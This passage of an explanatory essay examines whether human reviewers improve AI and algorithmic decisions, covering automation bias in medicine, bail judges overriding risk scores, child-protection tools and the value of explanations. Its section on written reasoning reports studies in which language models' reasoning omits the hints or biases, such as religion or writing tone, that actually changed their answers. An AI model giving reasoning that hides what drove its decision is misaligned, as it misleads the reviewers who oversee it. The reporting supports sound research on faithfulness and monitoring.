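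Loss of skill from lack of practice is harder to study because it takes months. The endoscopist finding that Emanuel and colleagues use comes from an observational study, so something other than the AI may have changed over the same period. The experiments above were too short to measure loss of skill. They show at most that experience protects people to some extent, as it did the radiologists and pathologists. An insurer that leaves routine files to its agent may struggle to give new doctors that experience.

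### Judging before seeing the output

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is meant to help them use the AI's output to refine their judgement instead of replacing it. In the heart-sound trial, judging first did not improve overall accuracy compared with seeing the AI's answer first. In the last block, people who judged first got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, a gap of that size in one block could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that judging first protects people from a failing system.

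Even when the AI works well, it may matter little whether professionals consult it before or after forming their own opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors who consulted an AI in either order diagnosed better than colleagues who used conventional resources.

In the last three blocks of the heart-sound trial, however, doctors' first answers were more accurate than the ones they settled on after seeing the AI's. An employer could keep the information in those first answers by sending cases where the doctor and the AI disagree to a colleague, instead of asking the same doctor to reconsider. Mello and colleagues propose an uncurated review of complex insurance requests in which, unlike in this trial, the reviewer would have no recommendation to switch to. Schlicker and colleagues add that independent assessment might preserve doctors' skills even where it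 doesn't improve accuracy, though it would take more time per case.

Having professionals judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation also produces a record. The researchers could tell that the AI had made people's answers worse only because half the participants had written down their own answers first. An insurer that asked its doctors to do this in one file out of twenty would learn how often they change their minds, and in which direction.

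### Warnings, training and nudges

According to Gosciak and colleagues, evidence that general warnings work is limited, and such warnings can also reduce trust in correct suggestions. The recruiters and lenders received an unusually specific warning, but it did not make them less likely to follow the discriminatory system.

Training in AI is not enough to ensure that professionals notice wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice was sound.

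The same approach has since produced the most encouraging result for any remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted by Qazi, Ali and colleagues in June 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw two cues. One was the model's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give them realistic expectations. The other was a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

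The improvement could be small or substantial, and it covers sound and flawed cases together, so it does not by itself show that the physicians caught more errors. They may also have deferred to the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. The light is in effect a form of escalation, and deferring to it would still help as long as it is usually right. But if all three rating models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will show green in the cases where a doctor most needs a warning.

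The traffic light seems the more promising of the two cues because it is about the individual case and so could change when the system fails. The heart-sound participants also knew their system's overall accuracy, and the 96% figure probably reassured them long after it had stopped being true.

### Planting errors in real work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short tasks on a screen, in which participants could not telephone the patient or ask a colleague. They may have been less careful than at work, because their mistakes harmed nobody, or more careful, because they had no interruptions and knew that researchers would mark their answers. Evidence from ordinary practice suggests that the problem occurs there too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and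 10% led to unnecessary drugs. The software that reads heart tracings is much older than language models, and doctors have long known that it makes mistakes.

Organisations can plant known errors to test reviewers before adopting a system, and also to measure their attention during ordinary work. Airports have done the latter for years with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and records whether the screener stops the bag. The closest equivalent in the experiments above is the caseworker study's difficult attention check, which 37% of participants failed. Gosciak and colleagues kept those participants in their main results because they thought divided attention was closer to real working conditions.

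To plant errors, the insurer would alter some of the agent's recommendations so that they wrongly refuse a claim, then make sure that no altered refusal reaches a patient. The main difficulty is that the insurer needs nearly 100 planted cases to estimate the share of errors a doctor catches to within about ten percentage points. At one case a day, that would take one doctor more than four months, though a team of ten could produce a combined estimate in two weeks. The insurer would also have to count the correct refusals that doctors overturn.

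Any extra vigilance is a benefit if it lasts, but planting errors also makes them more common, so the doctors may catch planted errors more often than they would catch rare real ones. The catch rate also depends on which errors are planted. A refusal that names the wrong patient is easy to plant and spot, while one based on a summary that leaves out a scanned physiotherapy letter takes more work to prepare, and a doctor can catch it only by opening the file.

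## Whether overrides make decisions better

Planted errors can show how many mistakes reviewers catch, but not whether their overrides in real cases are right. Some of the best evidence on that comes from American bail courts and child protection hotlines, where professionals have been free to override algorithms for years. Most of the tools studied are simple statistical scores much older than today's language models, but the studies are still useful because researchers could often find out what happened after the decision.

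### How bail scores work

After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. Many American courts give the judge a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. One of the best known is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which assigns points for nine factors, mostly the defendant's age and criminal record. Its developers appear to have set the points by fitting a statistical model to past cases and rounding the results to whole numbers.

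The points produce a six-level score for missing court, another for new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A local table then turns these predictions into a recommendation, such as cash bail. A county that tolerates less risk can recommend bail at a lower score without changing the predictions.

These scores are only moderately accurate, which leaves judges many errors to correct. *Man and machine* cites a review of six bail tools. Given a randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend and another who didn't, the tools would rank the first as riskier about 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

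### The outcomes nobody sees

Researchers cannot easily tell whether a judge's override corrected an error, because they see misconduct only among people whom a judge released. They call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose a tool recommends jailing 100 people, and the judge releases 40 of them, eight of whom offend. That 20% rate may not apply to the other 60, so it doesn't show that the tool is far too harsh. The judge may have released the 40 because their families came to court to vouch for them, and perhaps half of the other 60 would have offended if released. Comparing people with identical scores doesn't solve the problem, since the judge may have acted on facts that the score leaves out.

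One approach is to count outcomes for all defendants. The legal economist Megan Stevenson did this in a 2018 study of more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. Her comparison shows the reform's overall effect, but it cannot show which overrides were right.

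### The judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the algorithm that advised them. The algorithm recommended detaining the defendant in about 16% of 37,855 cases. Judges released 54% of those defendants anyway, and detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released.

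A strict judge sees less misconduct because she releases fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

To answer that, the researchers had to estimate what some jailed defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges by shift, so defendants arrested at the same time and place got a lenient or strict judge more or less by chance. For each score cutoff, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against their defendants' misconduct rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of the misconduct rate if every defendant below the cutoff had gone free. Many judges already released nearly all of these defendants, so the line did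 not have to extend far.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The researchers estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Misconduct among the people the judges released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released, which suggests that the people they detained would have had a lower misconduct rate, on average, than the people they released.

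The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and were no more experienced, but they were less likely to be former police officers. They also used information outside the score differently. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor, and too little to aggravating factors that pretrial staff had noted, such as a threat to the community. The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the more accurate judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less accurate judges attached more to demographic factors such as race.

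### Counting right and wrong overrides

The study's figures allow a rough test of the error formula, under which review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In this test, releasing a defendant is right if he would stay out of trouble, and detaining him is right if he would not. The figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 defendants.

| Override | Number | Right | Wrong |
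|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended detention, judge released | 86 | 61 | 25 |
| Algorithm recommended release, judge detained | 101 | 10 | 91 |
| Total | 187 | 71 | 116 |

The judges caught errors in 7.1% of cases (ec) and added errors in 11.6% ((1 − e)f), so review produced about 45 extra errors per 1,000 defendants. The least certain figure is the estimate that 10 of the 101 jailed defendants would have offended if released. But the judges would have caught as many errors as they added only if about 32 of the 101 would have offended, which is more than twice the estimated rate for everyone the algorithm recommended releasing.

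Most of the harm in this calculation comes from judges jailing people against the algorithm's advice. Their lenient overrides look much better, partly because most defendants avoid misconduct even when their scores are high. This result depends on treating wrong releases and unnecessary detentions as equally serious. If one defendant's misconduct counts as much as three unnecessary detentions, the 25 wrong releases outweigh the 61 right ones, and both kinds of override do net harm.

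### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The statistician Kosuke Imai and other researchers ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in some cases but not others. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature, without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 cases.

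Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to 75%. It did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, and the judge did not get noticeably better at choosing when to override.

Randomisation lets researchers compare the two groups despite the missing outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom 750 would behave well if released on a signature. Nobody knows that number, but random assignment makes it about equal in both groups. If the judge releases 600 well-behaved people without the score and 580 with it, the score has led to about 20 more unnecessary bail orders, which the researchers can work out without knowing who those 20 people are.

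The PSA never decided a case alone in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done, but that range was narrow enough to show that it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. The researchers got a similar result when they gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024.

The Dane County trial and the mid-Atlantic study, in which the algorithm beat most judges, measured different things, so their results may not conflict. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25% when working without the PSA. When most defendants behave well, a harsher rule will produce more unnecessary bail orders, even if it ranks them sensibly by risk. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in harshness by holding the release rate fixed. Dane County might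 therefore have improved the PSA's recommendations just by raising the score at which it recommended bail. The trial also involved only one judge, who may have been among the skilled 10%.

An older simulation supports the view that judges' main weakness is inconsistency. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past bail cases and estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. *Man and machine* reports that even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. Such a model reproduces their general habits but not their day-to-day variation.

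### When a hotline's scores were wrong

Child protection workers have a better record, as Green acknowledges in the case of Allegheny County. The county's tool scores each hotline report from 1 to 20. A fault created an accidental experiment when some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool calculated certain scores as if part of a family's history did not exist.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. This held even when the system labelled an investigation mandatory and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

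The workers knew what the caller had said and could also look up the records from which the software should have calculated the score, an advantage that most participants in experiments on automation bias lacked. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the workers were not just reacting to obvious errors. The recalculated score gave the researchers a benchmark for every case, including those nobody investigated. But it is only a better prediction, so a worker who departed from a faulty score did not necessarily make the right decision for the child.

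*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a later field experiment in which access to a similar score was randomly assigned across 4,681 reports. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. When the score was available, they could choose whether to consult it and whether to follow it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although teams investigated about the same share of families with or without it.

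Hospital records largely solve the selective-labels problem here, since they cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between the two groups. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family with a long history of reports. They did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

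The score predicted whether a child would end up in foster care, not whether an investigation would help. One child may have a very high score because of events years ago, while another with a lower score has just moved in with a violent adult. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. But the county could not let the algorithm decide alone, so this comparison rests on statistical modelling, unlike the finding on injuries.

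### Medicine and hiring

Bail judges often overrode good advice, whereas many doctors in automation-bias experiments accepted bad advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters. Studies of automation bias mostly concern diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern predictions about people's behaviour. Such predictions are bound to fail sometimes, and people tend to trust an algorithm less after seeing it fail.

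Overriding a rule does not always improve decisions in medicine or hiring. Angelova and colleagues cite research on atrial fibrillation in which most departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification, and a study in which managers who more often overrode a job test's recommendations hired worse employees. Both found that professionals were too confident in their reasons for making exceptions, though neither involved modern AI.

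In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. This shortfall was most common in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do best when people were more accurate than the AI, perhaps because they could then judge when to rely on it. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person usually made the result worse.

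This average supports Emanuel's argument against people correcting a system that outperforms them, but it covers very different tasks, and the experiments date from before mid-2023. Grimon and Mills think their results fit the pattern because their social workers had information that the algorithm lacked and understood what went into the score.

More recent medical trials are more favourable to the combination of doctor and AI. In a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference tools. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, but the uncertainty of about eight points either way means they could have done somewhat better or worse than the model.

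A Swedish trial tested AI in routine breast screening of more than 100,000 women and published its main results in 2026. Software sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every image without AI, and it gave no more false alarms. The trial shows that a hospital can gain from using AI to decide which mammograms need a second reader. It doesn't show whether the radiologists' overrides helped, because it had no group in which AI decided alone.

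### Effects on different groups

Overrides can create unequal treatment even when the recommendations are fair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research from Kentucky in which judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the racial gap there also grew because judges in counties with more white residents followed the tool more closely.

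Stevenson, by contrast, found that Kentucky's reform had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends. Differences between counties may explain part of this disagreement. If mostly white counties release more people and other counties do not, the statewide gap grows even when each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Stevenson's adjustment would remove much of that effect, but it would still leave any disparity that arises because the same judge overrides differently by race.

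In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants who were equally likely to offend. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so a court there would not necessarily have to choose between accuracy and fairness. In Dane County, the PSA did not significantly change the accuracy of decisions for any racial group or either sex. If the PSA alone had determined decisions, its unnecessary bail orders would have fallen especially often on non-white defendants. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men.

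The child protection studies found no increase in disparities. In Allegheny County, the tool did not significantly change them. Grimon and Mills found that workers without the score investigated low-risk Black children at unusually high rates, and that workers with the score investigated fewer of them. Gaps in harm between groups also halved, but that result was not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children in the study were Black.

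### When an override is likely to be right

A reviewer has good reason to override when she knows a relevant fact the system has not taken into account. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual facts as reasons to let judges depart from an algorithm. The physiotherapist's letter contains such a fact. Extra information is not enough by itself, since the less accurate bail judges had plenty of it and used it badly. An insurer could ask its doctors to name the fact behind each override and explain how it changes the answer under the rule.

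Overrides also help when a system fails in a way people can recognise. The Allegheny workers could compare a suspiciously low score with a thick family file. The doctors in the heart-sound trial could compare the AI's reading of each recording only with their own uncertain one. A reviewer therefore needs something independent to check the output against, such as the original records.

A legal decision may also depend on factors that a risk score does not measure. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges received a prediction of reoffending when sentencing. Judges often gave young defendants shorter sentences despite their high scores, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Many of those decisions would count as mistakes if the only measure were new crimes, but a sentence may also reflect how blameworthy the defendant is, which the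 score did not measure. Judges in Virginia also gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same score, and nothing in the law justifies that. Bail in the mid-Atlantic city was a better test of accuracy because judges there could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct.

Newer systems will probably change how often these conditions hold. A bail score uses a handful of facts, so a judge with the police report nearly always knows something more. A reviewer has fewer advantages over a language model that reads the whole file, mainly what she learns by speaking to someone or noticing that a document is missing. The model's errors may also be harder to recognise than a score's error of treating a long family history as zero. Llama 3's poor result in Dane County is weak evidence about such a system, because the researchers gave Llama 3 only 12 facts about each defendant.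 Better models will still leave the legal question open, because even a perfect prediction of reoffending would not determine how much leniency a 19-year-old deserves.

A court that wanted to let only its best judges override would struggle to identify them. In the mid-Atlantic study, judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, but even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates of skill were too imprecise to identify most individuals reliably. An institution could learn more by grouping overrides by the reason given. Sixty judges might together produce hundreds of overrides based on an out-of-state address, enough to show that it is a poor reason to jail someone.

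## Whether explanations help reviewers and can be trusted

A reviewer usually has to judge the explanation attached to an AI recommendation from one case, whereas a court can learn which reasons for overriding are good by comparing hundreds of decisions with their outcomes. The explanation can fail to help the reviewer tell good advice from bad, or it can inaccurately describe what produced the output.

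Inaccuracy and unhelpfulness are separate faults in an explanation. A reason that the software made up afterwards can still help an insurer's doctor see what to look for in the file. A printout of every number inside a language model would be accurate but useless to her.

### Laypeople and doctors looking at skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested several kinds of explanation on nearly 800 people. *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in August 2026. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI gave an answer for every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two. The table shows how much the AI's help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

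| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only a confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A heat map of the areas that contributed to the answer | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| A paragraph written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped users most when the AI was right and harmed their accuracy most when it was wrong. They still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the answer and confidence score alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. If these effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would remain the better option whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its explanations make users more accurate, even though they make users worse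 at rejecting bad advice. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, laypeople also found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They had to name the condition from a photograph, with no medical history and no list of options. Wrong AI answers barely changed their accuracy, whatever the explanation. But their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The result is therefore weak support for *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, which describes the physicians' expertise as a firewall.

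A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that experience protects people from deferring to the AI. The students did the same task and deferred more. However, Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, which also includes anyone who would have missed the other cases without the AI.

The physicians gained most from the AI's answer without an explanation (about 26 points) and least from the written explanations (about 18), though the difference could be due to chance. The written explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could be useful in a hospital where doctors ask for a second opinion when they feel unsure. The share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, but the order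 made no difference to final accuracy overall.

### What radiologists did with right and wrong advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's.

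| Format | GPT-4 right, explanation right | GPT-4 right, explanation wrong | GPT-4 wrong, explanation right | GPT-4 wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

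Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors.

The table supports that conclusion only in comparison with the list of five. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists matched its diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, which is no better than with hardly any explanation. Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being more accurate when the researchers asked it to reason step by step (80% of cases, against 75% when they did not). Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. GPT-4 was wrong on only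 four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so the right-hand columns are based on very few patients.

The list did badly, perhaps because five options look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth. This casts some doubt on the idea, which the FDA's 2022 guidance seemed to reflect, that a list is a safeguard because it makes the doctor choose. The radiologists also followed correct diagnoses just as readily when the step-by-step reasoning contained errors, so they may have been judging the diagnosis rather than the reasoning.

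### When an explanation does help

Researchers found the same problem before language models wrote the explanations. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see its inputs and weights, while others saw only its estimate. People who could see the inputs and weights of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But they did not follow the model more closely when doing so would have helped, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

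*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. In the paper's own experiment, 240 laypeople judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Explanations made people follow correct advice more often, but did not help them override wrong advice. People also followed the AI more when they could see that its photograph-based and specification-based assessments agreed. The AI was set up to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement did not make its advice more likely to be correct.

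Some results are more favorable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images with a plain AI, then diagnose them again with an AI that named and located the visual features behind its answer. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of the gain may come from seeing the images a second time, and the overall figures don't show whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong answers or accepted more right ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a clinician study that measured both and found that explanations improved the combined score.

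These mixed results may depend on how easily a reviewer can check the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking an answer was easier than working it out alone. For example, a person can check a line drawn through a maze much faster than they can solve the maze. A paragraph about an "irregular border" doesn't save that effort, because the reader still has to decide whether the border is irregular.

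Cancer staging classifies how far a cancer has spread. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports that one type of explanation let radiologists catch errors by checking individual lesions on the scan, but did not let them evaluate the logic that turned those lesions into a stage.

Companies should not rely on users' reports of whether an explanation helps. Truss and Schmitt (2026) found in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* that adding AI-written text to technical charts raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. In the dermatology experiments, laypeople went wrong because they trusted the written explanations.

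### How after-the-fact explanations work

The written explanations in Xu's experiments could not have described how the AI reached its diagnosis, because one model classified the photograph and a separate language model then wrote a justification for that classification. When the first model mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the explanation described the mole's two halves as mismatched. The explanations rarely included features that were absent from the photograph, but they relied on ambiguous ones that fit the diagnosis.

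Other after-the-fact methods examine the model that made the decision. A heat map shows which parts of an image contributed most to the output, but not whether the colour or the border of a mole mattered. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a result. One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The weights serve as the explanation, but they describe an approximation of the model near that one case, which is the kind of substitute Rudin objects to.

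According to Mishra and colleagues, explanation methods often conflict on the same case. They can conflict even when all the calculations are correct. Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income or who has been in a job for less than a year, and an applicant fails both tests.

The simplest method replaces one input at a time with an ordinary value and sees whether the decision changes. It gives both inputs a score of zero, since either problem alone is enough for a refusal. SHAP, another popular method, starts from an application with neither problem, adds the problems in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Count an approval as 0 and a refusal as 1. If the debt comes first, it turns an approval into a refusal. If it comes second, the job has already caused the refusal and the debt adds nothing. So

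debt's share = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½

and the job gets the other half. The first method correctly shows that fixing one problem would not have saved the applicant, and the second divides the blame between them. A refusal letter based on the first method would have no reason to give, while one based on the second would name two.

An attribution also depends on which "ordinary value" the software uses for comparison. An income of $40,000 looks like a serious weakness compared with an average of $70,000 for approved applicants, but it hardly counts compared with the lowest income the lender has ever accepted, say $39,000. A reviewer who sees only a bar chart of attributions cannot tell which comparison the software made.

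### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text comes from the model that makes the decision and can influence the result, so there is more reason to think it is the real explanation. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

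In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length does not show that reasoning is complete. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews this work and extends it to 12 open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can run. Their reasoning mentioned the hint at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

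Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. This matters for reviewers because an insurer's doctor or a loan officer would normally see a short final answer. The exact percentages are uncertain because Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying the same texts gave rates almost 13 points apart.

A reviewer cannot find an omission by checking that each sentence is true. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), dermatologists gave the reasoning of two medical models high scores for factual accuracy, often close to the maximum, whether or not the diagnosis was correct.

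Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. If it mentions an improper factor, such as an applicant's religion, the reviewer has good grounds to investigate, but she learns much less if no such factor appears. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to how the most advanced models reach their answers.

### A loan refused for the wrong reason

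Planted hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar omissions in simulated decisions about loans, hiring and university admissions. They gave seven language models pairs of applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision. In its written reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

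One of the models, Gemma 3 27B, also approved applicants 4.4 percentage points more often when their applications had a formal tone, and its reasoning seldom mentioned the tone. The tests used older models and made-up applicants, but a lender could face the same problem with any system that reads free text.

Suppose a woman asks for $15,000 to repair her roof. Her file includes a short statement in informal English. The lender's model recommends refusal because debt payments take up 41% of her income. The figure is correct, but the model would have recommended approval if she had written more formally. A loan officer could check several things:

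1. She adds up the debts from the bank statements and gets 41%. If she stops here, she will probably confirm the refusal.
2. She reads the lender's policy, which accepts up to 43% from people who have never missed a payment. The applicant never has. The officer can now override the refusal without knowing what caused it.
3. If the policy has no fixed limit, she looks up similar cases. If the model recommended approval for 45 of the last 60 applicants with the same ratio and a clean record, the ratio is unlikely to be the whole reason.
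4. She lowers the ratio to 30% in a test copy and runs the model again. If it still recommends refusal, curing the stated problem would not have helped.
5. She restores the 41% and rewrites the statement formally without changing any facts. If the model now recommends approval, the tone made the difference.

She should run each version several times, because language models can give different answers to the same file. The result also matters for the refusal letter, because American lenders must give applicants the specific principal reasons, and a statement about debt, though true, would not be one of them.

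An auditor can run the fifth check on many files. Suppose the two versions get different decisions in 70 of 1,000 pairs, and the formal version gets the favorable one in 57 of those. If tone made no difference, each version should be favored about 35 times. A split of 57 to 13 is more than five standard deviations from that, which is too far to be chance. Formal writing would have raised the rate of favorable decisions by 4.4 percentage points.

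### Evidence a reviewer can check

The loan officer's tests did not require her to believe the model's explanation. Other aids differ in how much she can verify for herself.

| Aid | What the reviewer can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Links to source evidence | Whether the record supports the stated fact | Records the system missed, unless she searches the file |
| Stated uncertainty | Nothing, in a single case | Whether "90% sure" really means right nine times in ten |
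| Known failure cases | Whether her case resembles one | Failures that nobody has found |
| Changing one input | Whether it changes the recommendation | Factors that nobody thinks to test |
| An interpretable model | The whole calculation | Whether the inputs are true, unless she checks the records |

A reviewer can check some explanations without trusting the system. She can check the evidence it cites, change one input to see whether the recommendation changes, and work through the calculation if the model is interpretable. To do this, she needs the original records and the same version of the system that made the recommendation. She has to rely on other people's testing to know whether the system's stated uncertainty is accurate and where the system is known to fail.

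People seem to value source evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 non-experts decided whether to accept an AI's verdicts on factual claims. They most often named the underlying documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed weak. The documents were one click away on the same screen. In an earlier experiment with links to outside sources, participants opened at least one link only 22–28% of the time. An unopened link may do harm by making an answer look researched, as with the dermatology doctors who gave up correct answers when they thought a source backed the model.

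Stated uncertainty can help a reviewer decide where to spend her time, and an institution can test its accuracy. If a lender's model assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 recommendations, about 100 should be wrong. If 180 are wrong, the model is overconfident. Some systems withhold advice when their confidence is low, which protects the reviewer from weak recommendations. But as *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out, without timely feedback she cannot tell whether the withheld advice would have helped.

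A warning about known failures works best when it is specific. A doctor can use "The agent often misses dates in handwritten letters" to decide which pages to read, but can't do that with "AI can make mistakes." Such warnings depend on someone collecting the errors and passing them on to reviewers.

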